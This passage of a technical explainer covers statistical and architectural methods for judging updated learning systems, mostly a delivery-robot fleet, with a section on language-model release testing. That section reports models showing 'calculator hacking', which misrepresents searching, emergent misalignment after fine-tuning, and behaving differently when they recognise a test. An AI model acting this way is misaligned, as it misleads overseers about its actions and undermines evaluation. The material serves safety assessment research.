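After 100,000 trips without a serious injury, the serious injury rate could still be as high as 30 per million trips, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 per million, the company needs about 3 million such trips, which would take the whole fleet 300 days. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6 million. If one serious injury occurs during the test, the company needs about 4.7 million trips in total for 95% confidence.

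A candidate also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 1 per million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million trips without an injury. For an 80% chance, its true rate must be about 1 in 13 million. If the company ran the dangerous candidate for 3 million trips on real pavements, the test would seriously injure nine people on average. A simulator could run the same number of trips without hurting anyone, but the bound would apply only to the simulated streets.

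Car makers have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), showing very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) aims for a more modest claim that a developer can support before a vehicle is in extensive use. For the delivery fleet, such a claim might cover only the next stage of a release. With a bound of 30 per million trips, the chance of causing a serious injury is at most about 3% over the next 1,000 trips and 26% over a full day of 10,000 trips. The company might accept the risk of the 1,000 trips but not that of the full day.

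### Replaying past incidents

The company can learn more from its existing records by rebuilding past incidents in a simulator and giving the candidate control a few seconds before each one. In three years the incumbent would have caused about 11 serious injuries. If the candidate avoids 8 of them in replay, it looks 73% safer.

That figure is too favourable, because the log contains only situations in which the incumbent failed. Almost any policy that behaved differently would avoid some of those injuries, and the candidate's new failures are missing from the log. Its 3 injuries per million could be 0.3 from the old kinds of accident and 2.7 from new ones. To look for new failures, the company also has to replay trips that the incumbent completed safely, especially busy ones.

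The log also can't show how other people would have reacted to the candidate, so a successful replay is stronger evidence when the robot stops so early that their reactions would make no difference. Incident replay is therefore useful for checking that an old fault is gone, but it gives a poor estimate of the candidate's injury rate.

### Simulating more of the hazardous scenes

Most trips are uneventful, so a test made of ordinary trips spends nearly all its time on scenes that could hardly injure anyone. The alternative is to simulate hazardous scenes far more often than they occur, and correct for this afterwards. If tᵢ is the share of trips that include scene i, and qᵢ is the chance of a serious injury in that scene, the injury rate is

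R = Σ tᵢ qᵢ.

In this example, the scenes are rare enough for the company to ignore trips that include more than one of them.

| Scene | Share of trips | Chance of injury, incumbent | Chance of injury, candidate | Injuries per million trips, incumbent | Injuries per million trips, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child steps out between parked cars | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.4 | 2.2 |
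| A cyclist crosses at speed | 1 in 2,000 | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | Nearly all | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In 10,000 simulated versions of the first scene, the incumbent would injure about 40 children and the candidate about 220, a difference that is easy to detect. On real streets, the fleet would need 27 years to encounter that scene 10,000 times. Simulation also makes the 3/n rule much easier to satisfy. To show that this scene adds at most 1 injury per million trips, the company must show that q is at most 1%, which takes 300 simulated scenes without an injury.

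The saving depends on four assumptions. The company must know how often each scene occurs. If children step out on 1 trip in 5,000, the candidate's total is 5.2 per million instead of 3. The simulated children must vary as much as real ones in height, speed and clothing, and the simulator must correctly predict who gets hurt. The list of scenes must include the dangerous ones, because this method provides no evidence about "everything else".

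Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe a weaker claim that does not need exact frequencies. If every scene type with a high failure rate is more common in the test than in service, and the scenes within each type are equally varied in both, the system's failure rate in the test is at least as high as in service. A low failure rate in the test is then evidence of a low failure rate in service. They add that a fault in the software that generates the tests, or a wrong judgement about which scenes are difficult, could invalidate this argument. When engineers choose scenes because they expect software faults there, rather than because of known hardware limits, the weaker claim holds only on average.

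The choice of simulator also affects the result. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises. A simulator trained only on uneventful trips may be least accurate in the scenes the company most needs to test.

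### Near misses as a substitute

Minor collisions and near misses happen often enough to count, but estimating injuries from them can be misleading because an update can change the ratio of these events to injuries. The incumbent has 200 minor collisions for each serious injury, while the candidate has 50. This could happen if the candidate gave people more room but drove faster, and so hit them less often but harder. If the company applied the incumbent's ratio to the candidate, it would predict 0.75 serious injuries per million trips, a quarter of the true rate.

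A better substitute is a dangerous state that almost every serious injury must pass through. The mathematics in Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, covers any such event, including "the reaching of hazardous system states". For a delivery robot, the state might be "within half a metre of a person and still moving faster than 1 metre per second". The injury rate is then

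P(injury) = P(state) × P(injury | state).

If the robots never enter that state in 100,000 test trips, its rate is at most 30 per million trips. If at most 1 in 30 such events would cause a serious injury, the injury rate is at most 1 per million trips. Assuming the 1 in 30 figure lets the company run 100,000 test trips instead of 3 million. That figure should come from crash tests and medical data rather than the incumbent's history, because the candidate may enter the state at a higher speed.

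### Reasoning from the incumbent's record

The 3/n rule doesn't use anything the company knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

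For example, the assessor may have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding engineering goal ε, when the limit to prove is a higher rate p. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and only just above p if the assessor is wrong, where a clean test is least likely to expose the problem. After n trips without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

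c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, the limit is 1 failure in 100 million runs and the required confidence is 95%. With a prior confidence of 90%, a developer needs 75.5 million runs without a failure, compared with 300 million under the 3/n rule.

The delivery company can't apply this method directly to serious injuries, because the method as developed assumes a record without failures and the incumbent has already injured people. The company could apply it to deaths. Suppose the fleet has never killed anyone, the limit is 1 death in 10 million trips, and the engineering goal is 1 in a billion.

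| Prior confidence | Trips without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29.7 million |
| 80% | 15.7 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 94% | 1.9 million |
| 95% | None |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the method saves almost nothing compared with the 30 million trips required by the 3/n rule.

The incumbent's record enters the calculation through a second belief, the confidence φ that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent. Salako and colleagues found that a longer clean record for the incumbent increases confidence in the candidate only up to a point. In three of their examples, the benefit peaked after 460 to 530 million clean runs of the incumbent and then declined. This happened because their stated beliefs left open the possibility that a candidate would just miss the limit if the incumbent were extremely safe, so the method had to allow for it. They also found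 that a short incumbent record could leave the developer needing more new runs than if it had ignored the incumbent.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues removed this effect with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement: the assessor has confidence φ that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, however safe the incumbent turns out to be. As the incumbent's clean record grows, confidence in the candidate approaches the value given by the formula above with φ in place of θ, so the table can be read for φ too. Once confidence reaches that limit, a longer incumbent record does not increase it further.

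Adding an independent emergency brake could justify this belief. If the brake can only make the robot stop in more situations, then on any trip where the new system kills someone, the old system would presumably have done so too. Retraining a policy doesn't have this property, because it can introduce failures that the old system didn't have. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also warn that a change intended to improve performance need not improve safety, and the candidate that reduces minor collisions is such a change.

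More recently, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examined how much an old record may be worth when conditions change. In its example, a car that had driven safely in winter would now drive in summer, when the share of adverse scenes fell from 14% to 9%. With φ set at 0.9 and 200 clean summer scenarios assumed, a record of 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised confidence in the summer claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, about as much as 120 extra summer scenarios would have. The car's software stayed the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

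### Is "no worse than before" the point at issue?

Starting from the belief that the candidate is probably no more dangerous than the incumbent looks circular, because that is what the company set out to learn. It is circular in the extreme case, where φ already equals the confidence a regulator requires. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory would then allow the developer to skip operational testing of the candidate entirely.

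But φ needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues would base it on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. The 3/n rule gives a sense of how much history that takes. If none of the company's last 20 comparable updates made the robots more dangerous, the share of harmful updates could still be about 14%, so a cautious φ is 86%. The company would then need about 11 million trips without a death. To justify a φ of 95%, it would need 59 harmless updates in a row, and it is hard to establish that an update was harmless when deaths and serious injuries are so rare.

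The reply works better for an added emergency brake than for a retrained policy. None of Li and colleagues' updated planners, for example, drove measurably better than before. For a retrained policy, a company without a good record of its own should therefore set φ near 50%, which gives roughly the same result as the 3/n rule. The method is still useful in that case, because the company has to state a number that a regulator can challenge.

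### Predicting side effects from the training data

If a delivery robot uses a language model to take spoken instructions, further training can weaken the model's safeguards or change its other traits. Engineers can check the data for this risk before training begins. One method uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) that corresponds to a trait.

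*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. It pairs system prompts with varied questions to get 150 sets of activations for each end of a trait. If h₊ is the average for prompts that call for the trait and h₋ the average for prompts that call for its opposite, the direction is

d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖.

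To screen new training data, engineers can run the original model on the proposed answers and on its own answers to the same questions. The projected shift is

(h_data − h_own) · d.

A large shift towards "complies with dangerous requests" would be a reason to inspect the data, even if no single answer looked harmful. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model on answers written in the voice of an evil character moved its activations further along an "evil" direction than fine-tuning on incorrect advice did, and the model then expressed that trait more strongly. But this experiment compared activations from the original and the fine-tuned model, so it is better evidence that the shift and the behaviour occur together than that engineers can predict the behaviour before training.

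Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several ways to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three language models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others. The best forecast came from giving other models the same training, and had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the actual side effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Instructing the model to show the trait, without any training, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached about 0.35, and one set of them got the direction of the change right 64% of the time.

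Some harmless-looking training had harmful effects. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to be more cooperative, all three became more willing to help with harmful requests. They ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some results. Even so, a company could reasonably train a cheaper model on its data and use the side effects to decide which tests to run first on the real candidate. A correlation of 0.71 is too low to justify skipping tests, and Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning. Screening is also limited because training data can pass safety checks and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed.

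### Replaying ordinary traffic through a language model

Once the candidate exists, engineers can test it on real conversations from the past. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the previous model.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
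3. Have the candidate write the next reply.
4. Use an automated grader to count each kind of misbehaviour, and treat its frequency as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to live traffic and compare.

The replay used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For types of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

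The predicted frequencies were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would remain as common as before. The replay did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most, but worse on 6 of the 9 that changed little. The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. (These forecasts include an improvement that the researchers made after the release, but before they looked at the results from live traffic.)

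Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. That is encouraging, but a company has to measure these differences before it relies on replay, for example by replaying the incumbent and comparing the result with its own record.

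A sample can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as the delivery company does with hazardous street scenes.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a new action may need a tool response that was never logged. For coding agents, the OpenAI team had another language model simulate the missing responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of these aids.

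Another advantage of real traffic is that it doesn't look like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in service, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it identified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of live conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. Models also increasingly act on this recognition, according to figures for Anthropic's latest models quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Engineers can't rule out recognition by checking whether a model mentions being tested, because a model may notice a test without saying so (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

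### A rule that joins gain and harm

The company can combine its separate estimates of gain and harm in one rule. Let G be the reduction in minor collisions, H the candidate's rate of serious injuries, H₀ a fixed baseline for that rate, and h the largest increase the company will allow. It accepts the candidate only if

L(G) > 0 and U(H) − H₀ ≤ h,

where L is a 95% lower confidence bound and U is a 95% upper confidence bound. Because both conditions must hold, a candidate that adds too much harm can pass only if its upper bound is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time however large the gain is. The company therefore doesn't have to divide the 5% between the two conditions, although it still has to correct for testing several candidates.

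Suppose the baseline is 1 serious injury per million trips and the company allows an increase of 0.5 per million. It measures the gain on 400,000 ordinary simulated trips and the harm on 10,000 simulations of each hazardous scene. It treats the current model's rate of 2 minor collisions per 10,000 trips as known. After the first candidate fails, engineers retrain it with more data on children and cyclists.

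| | First candidate | Retrained candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions in 400,000 trips | 60 | 63 |
| Lower bound on gain, per 10,000 trips | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Injuries in 10,000 scenes with a child | 220 | 30 |
| Injuries in 10,000 scenes with a cyclist | 12 | 6 |
| Upper bound on serious injuries, per million trips | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Upper bound on added harm, per million trips | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Decision | Reject | Release in stages |

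The injury bounds split the 5% between the two scenes and rest on the assumption that everything else still causes 0.2 injuries per million trips. For the first candidate, even the lower bound on added harm is about 1.4 per million, so it is unlikely to pass after further testing. If 0.5 had fallen between the lower and upper bounds, the company would have kept the incumbent and run more simulations. With data from ordinary trips alone, both candidates would have failed, because even with no serious injuries in all 400,000 trips, the upper bound would have been 7.5 per million.

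The baseline has to stay fixed because small losses can add up over monthly updates, as they did with braking on ice. Twelve updates that each added 0.5 injuries per million would raise the rate from 1 to 7.

The retrained candidate's approval still depends on the assumed 0.2 for all other scenes. That figure could double without breaking the limit, but confirming that it is no higher than 0.4 would take 7.5 million ordinary trips without an injury of that kind. The company has to support the assumption with replays of ordinary trips and counts of dangerous states, and keep checking it after release.

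## Letting a system learn online within fixed safety limits

The estimates described so far apply to a finished candidate, which an online learner never has. The main way to permit online learning anyway is to keep safety in a part of the system that doesn't learn. Engineers verify that part before release and show that it keeps the robot safe whatever the learned part proposes. (Other methods limit how far the parameters themselves may move.)

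### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test complex new controllers and to update control software while a system was running. It has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simpler fallback controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each time step:

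1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as continuing at 2 metres per second.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's state one step later.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If it is, the robot carries out the action. If not, the fallback takes over.

The monitor has to check for recoverability because harm can become unavoidable before it happens. A robot moving at full speed 10 centimetres from a person hasn't hit anyone yet, but no controller could stop it in time.

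If the fallback simply brakes as hard as it can, a state is recoverable when

l ≥ d + v²/(2a) + ε,

where l is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d is the gap the robot must leave, v is its speed, a is its braking deceleration and ε allows for sensor error. At 2 metres per second on dry stone, a delivery robot needs 0.34 metres to stop. With d = 0.3 metres and ε = 0.05 metres, it must have at least 0.69 metres of clear space.

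Suppose the robot is 1 metre from someone standing still, and the monitor checks ten times a second. One more step at full speed would leave 0.8 metres, so the monitor allows it. A second step would leave 0.6 metres, so the fallback brakes instead, and the robot stops about 0.46 metres from the person.

This check doesn't use the learned controller's parameters, so they can change at any time without a new safety test. Engineers must still verify the fallback, the distance measurements, the prediction of the robot's motion and the software that switches controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using Simplex in addition to testing and verification before release, which supply the monitor's thresholds and safety constraints.

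A bad learner can still raise the risk, because every takeover relies on the fallback. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 takeovers. If the learner causes a takeover on one trip in 100, the fallback fails once per million trips, which is as often as the fleet now causes serious injuries. If the learner deteriorates and causes a takeover on one trip in 10, the fallback fails ten times as often. The company should therefore count takeovers and stop the learning if their rate exceeds a set limit.

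### Neural Simplex

In the original design, once the fallback took over, it stayed in control until someone re-enabled the other controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for handing control back and a way for the learned controller to improve while the fallback is in control.

The test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback controller took over if an action would leave less than 0.41 metres of clear space. It stopped the rover, turned it to a safe heading and drove it until the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between these distances keeps the two controllers from alternating at every step.

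While the fallback drove, the learned controller kept proposing actions, and a simulation computed where each would have led. The reward was −20,000 for an unrecoverable action and 10,000 for reaching the target. This let the controller train on the dangerous actions it proposed without the rover carrying them out.

In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained policies without these penalties. They replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained only on the replacement. The resulting policies proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained with penalties never did.

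In the main rover experiment, the researchers first trained the learned controller for 5 million time steps. They then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs and drove for a total of 70,974 time steps, with one retraining update at each step. Finally, they tested four versions of the learned controller without the fallback, all from the same 1,000 starting positions.

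| Result in 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover had met, helped more than another 3 million steps of the initial training. However, the experiment took place entirely in simulation, with obstacles in the same places during training and testing. The final controller still needed the fallback because it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs.

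### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Neural Simplex relies on a fallback that engineers design in advance, which may no longer work if the ground changes. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) recomputes the fallback from the latest sensor data each time the fallback takes over. The fallback takes over before the robot reaches the safety limit, to allow for delays in computing and braking.

The learner in Real-DRL also trains on the fallback's successful recoveries. Phan and colleagues had avoided this because a learner that imitates a cautious fallback may perform worse. Mao and colleagues keep the recoveries separate from the learner's own experience and use more of them when the robot is close to the safety limit. An earlier design, *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), had already used the fallback for a second purpose, correcting unsafe learning.

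Mao and colleagues tested the method on a real four-legged robot. Within 20 runs of 15 seconds each, the learner could walk safely with the fallback switched off. With the fallback on, the robot stayed safe when the researchers kicked it, pushed it sideways or dropped loads of about 4 pounds on its back. On simulated rough ground with unexpected ice, Real-DRL passed all four waypoints in 45 seconds, while its fallback alone took 56 seconds. Neural Simplex collided with an obstacle after two waypoints. The comparison gives only one result for each method, so it doesn't show how often each would fail.

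Abrupt takeovers can also disrupt learning. If ten different dangerous proposals all lead to the same emergency stop, the outcome gives the learner no information about which proposal was worst. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two controllers' actions instead:

a = (1 − λ) a_learned + λ a_safe, with λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

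The margin m falls from 1 when the system is well within its limits to 0 at the boundary, and p is a learned number that sets how late the fallback steps in. At m = 0.5, the fallback's share λ is 38% if p = 1 and 8% if p = 5. At the boundary, λ is always 100%, so the fallback can still take over fully as a last resort.

In four simulated tasks, with five runs of each, this method never violated a safety limit. Ordinary Simplex switching had no violations in two of the tasks but averaged 50 per run with a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). It also scored only 17.5 on the quadrotor task, compared with 740.8 for blending. Switching scored slightly better than blending at controlling insulin. Cao and colleagues also ran their method on a real cart that balances a pole, and its performance improved as it learned.

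A blend of two safe actions isn't always safe. If the learned controller steers a delivery robot to the left of a pram and the fallback steers it to the right, the average steers it straight at the pram. The motors can always carry out the blended action, but the company would need a monitor that checks the blended action itself.

A robot that keeps switching controllers could also stay safe but never reach its goal. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) gives conditions under which the switching ends and the system reaches its goal. Roughly, each recovery must make more progress toward the goal than the action that triggered it lost. The proof holds only if the model and the safety certificate are correct.

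### Optimising on a learned model and checking on a fixed one

A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, gave such a controller two models of the same system:

- fixed model: x̄ₖ₊₁ = A x̄ₖ + B uₖ
- learned model: x̃ₖ₊₁ = A x̃ₖ + B uₖ + O(x̃ₖ, uₖ)

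Here x is the state, such as position and speed, u is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. O is a correction that the system learns from data, perhaps with a neural network. The controller chooses the inputs that

minimise cost(x̃, u), subject to x̄ₖ ∈ X ⊖ Rₖ and uₖ ∈ U ⊖ K Rₖ at every step.

X and U are the sets of permitted states and inputs. K is a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan, and Rₖ is the set of deviations that could remain after k steps. The symbol ⊖ means shrinking the permitted set before it by the set after it. The plan must also end in a region where a known feedback rule can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

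For example, a robot's centre line might run 50 centimetres from the point where a wheel would drop off the kerb. The fixed model is wrong by at most 2 centimetres per step, and feedback halves any earlier deviation. The deviation can then reach 2 centimetres after one step, 3 after two and 3.5 after three, but it never exceeds 4. The planned path must therefore stay at least 2 centimetres from that point at the first step, 3 at the second, and so on. If the pavement slopes, the learned model can help the robot steer more smoothly, but the controller can't use it to reduce those margins.

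Aswani and colleagues proved that if a permitted plan exists at the start and the error stays within its bound, a permitted plan exists at every later step. After each step, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and correct for the latest error, because the reserved margin is wide enough. The proof holds however bad the learned model is. They tested the method on real equipment, including a quadrotor.

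The disadvantage is that the limits stay as cautious after a year of data as they were on the first day. If the error bound is very wide, there may also be no plan that satisfies the limits.

### Safe sets that grow as data arrive

Another approach uses new data to relax the limits. Engineers begin with a wide range of possible conditions and compute the states from which the robot can avoid failure in all of them. As data narrow the range, the set of safe states grows. Bajcsy, in *Updating Safety Online*, a set of lecture slides, defines the set with a value function:

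V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, min over time, of l(x(t)).

The function l is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states. If V(x) is positive, the best control avoids failure from state x even under the worst disturbance. The learner can take any action inside the set of states where V(x) is positive, and the safety controller takes over at the edge of that set.

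One way to narrow the range is to rule out values that contradict a measurement. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) does this for linear systems. Suppose a delivery robot's initial model allows for a friction coefficient as low as 0.05, which gives a stopping distance of 4.1 metres. The robot brakes hard on a clear stretch and measures a deceleration of 3.0 metres per second squared, with an error of at most 0.5. The true deceleration is therefore at least 2.5, and the worst-case stopping distance falls to 0.8 metres. If a second measurement with the same error bound gives 3.4, the distance falls to 0.69 metres.

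The calculation assumes that the surface stays the same. If the robot took both measurements on grit and then rolls onto ice, it will allow 0.69 metres for a stop that needs 4.1 metres.

Another method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely disturbances at each state and narrows it where there are more data. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), the resulting bound is correct at any single state with probability p. This is a weaker guarantee than being correct at all states at once. If p were 99% and errors were independent, the bound would hold at all of 100 states only 37% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are usually related, so the real figure would differ, and it can't be calculated from p alone.

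The computation can also be slow. In an example from Bajcsy's slides, recomputing the whole safe set took 51.7 seconds, starting from the previous answer took 12.5, and updating only the affected parts took 0.9. At 2 metres per second, a robot would travel about 103, 25 and 1.8 metres in those times. It would have to use the old set until the new one was ready, which is dangerous if conditions have worsened. To avoid the delay, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) moves the safety analysis offline. Engineers prove safety in advance for a family of models, and the robot updates only its estimate of which model applies.

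Physical experiments suggest that the approach can work. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes a quadrotor that learned without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single moving point. Its controller could intervene at the edge of the safe set and also when new observations reduced confidence in the safety guarantee. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance, the quadrotor retreated. In tests in turbulent wind, the controllers in *Neural Barriers* (2026) became less cautious as data accumulated and remained safe. With online learning alone, predictions did not closely match the measured disturbance until about 35 seconds into the test, so the starting limits had to be wide enough for that period.

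These methods are harder to apply to complicated robots. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), they often need an initial safe policy or safe set, tend to be overcautious, and can be hard to scale to systems with many variables. In *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhou, Oguz and colleagues compress the state to a few numbers and switch to the fallback when the estimated probability of being safe drops to a threshold. This makes the problem manageable, but safe and unsafe states can have the same compressed description, so the method only estimates safety.

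### Conservative bandits

For some choices, the company may only need to limit how much it loses while it learns. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the learner to earn at least a fixed share of what a default option would have earned:

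μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every t,

where μ(aₛ) is the average reward of the option picked in round s, μ₀ is that of the default and α is the permitted loss. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the option that could plausibly be best. It then adds up the lowest plausible rewards for its past choices and for this one. If the total meets the requirement, it tries the option. Otherwise, it picks the default.

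Suppose 90% of a robot's trips by the ramp are on time, the company allows a 10% loss relative to that rate, and the robot could try a new riverside path. After nine trips by the ramp, the expected number of on-time trips is 8.1. The requirement for ten trips is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, which is also 8.1, so the robot can take the riverside path on the tenth trip even if it is certain to be late. If the company allowed only a 1% loss, the robot would have to take the ramp 99 times first. Once the data show that at least 81% of riverside trips are on time, further trips that way no longer use up the 10% allowance.

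The requirement holds at every round with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the company chooses δ. Meeting it means the learner takes longer to benefit from the best option. With K alternatives, the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to K/(αμ₀), so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the extra loss. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

Later work changes what the limit covers. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits the loss in the rewards actually received, rather than in average rewards. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to have an expected reward close to the default's.

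A limit on the total allows many good trips to offset a very bad one, which is acceptable for punctuality but not for injuries. The company could use a conservative bandit to choose routes while a monitor and a fallback controller prevent collisions.

### Where fixed limits fail

Some situations have no safe fallback. A robot can usually stop safely on a pavement but not on tram tracks, so its fallback must be able to finish the crossing or its monitor must keep it from starting. Similarly, the artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues simulated has a fallback that turns off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin already in the body. The monitor therefore has to predict the effect of each dose before the pump delivers it.

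The assumed bounds can also be wrong. If the engineers assumed dry stone but the pavement is covered with packed snow, the robot that began to brake 0.8 metres from a person will hit that person at about 1.3 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback worked as designed. If the engineers assume ice everywhere, the robot needs about 4.4 metres of clear space to travel at full speed, so it will crawl along any busy street.

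Software can watch for broken assumptions, but it may detect them too late. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that rebuilds the safety rules after a violation, but the formal guarantees may no longer hold when the violation is detected. Mao and colleagues' proof also assumes a bound on the error in the fallback's model, so they added a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and compensates if it grows too large.

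A monitor that relies on learned perception can fail along with the controller it supervises. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose internal state no longer represents a hidden obstacle, so its world model predicts a clear path and its planner chooses that path. A monitor with the same internal state would approve the plan. They also warn that models that share data and representations can fail together.

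*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the design to perception, notes that backup computers don't protect against faults they share. It recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensors. Even different sensors can fail together. Suppose a delivery robot's camera misses 1 person in 10,000 and its separate distance sensor misses 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 10 million encounters. But if half the camera's misses happen in heavy snow, when the distance sensor misses 1 in 10, both miss the same person about once in 200,000 encounters. The monitor's perception model should also stay locked while the robot learns, since changes to that model would alter the safety check.

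Finally, some harms can't be written as a set of states to avoid. Suppose a system advises people about their medicines and learns from their reactions. Whether an answer does harm depends on the person's health and on what they do next, and the system can't reliably measure either. It has no measurement equivalent to the distance to an obstacle, and refusing to answer isn't always safe. The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was a harm of this kind. A filter can block certain phrases or topics, but it can't guarantee safety the way a braking calculation can.

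### Adaptive control in aircraft

Aircraft designers worked with self-adjusting controllers long before modern neural networks. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had a control system that changed its own gain, which is how strongly it responds to an error. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. The official investigation attributed the loss of control to the pilot's distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, after an electrical disturbance had added to his workload. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the adaptive system kept its gain too high, and the aircraft pitched rapidly up and down and broke up, killing him.

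The adaptive system therefore prevented the recovery, although it didn't start the accident. An independent monitor might have helped, but only if it had recognised the oscillation and switched to a suitable fixed gain within seconds.

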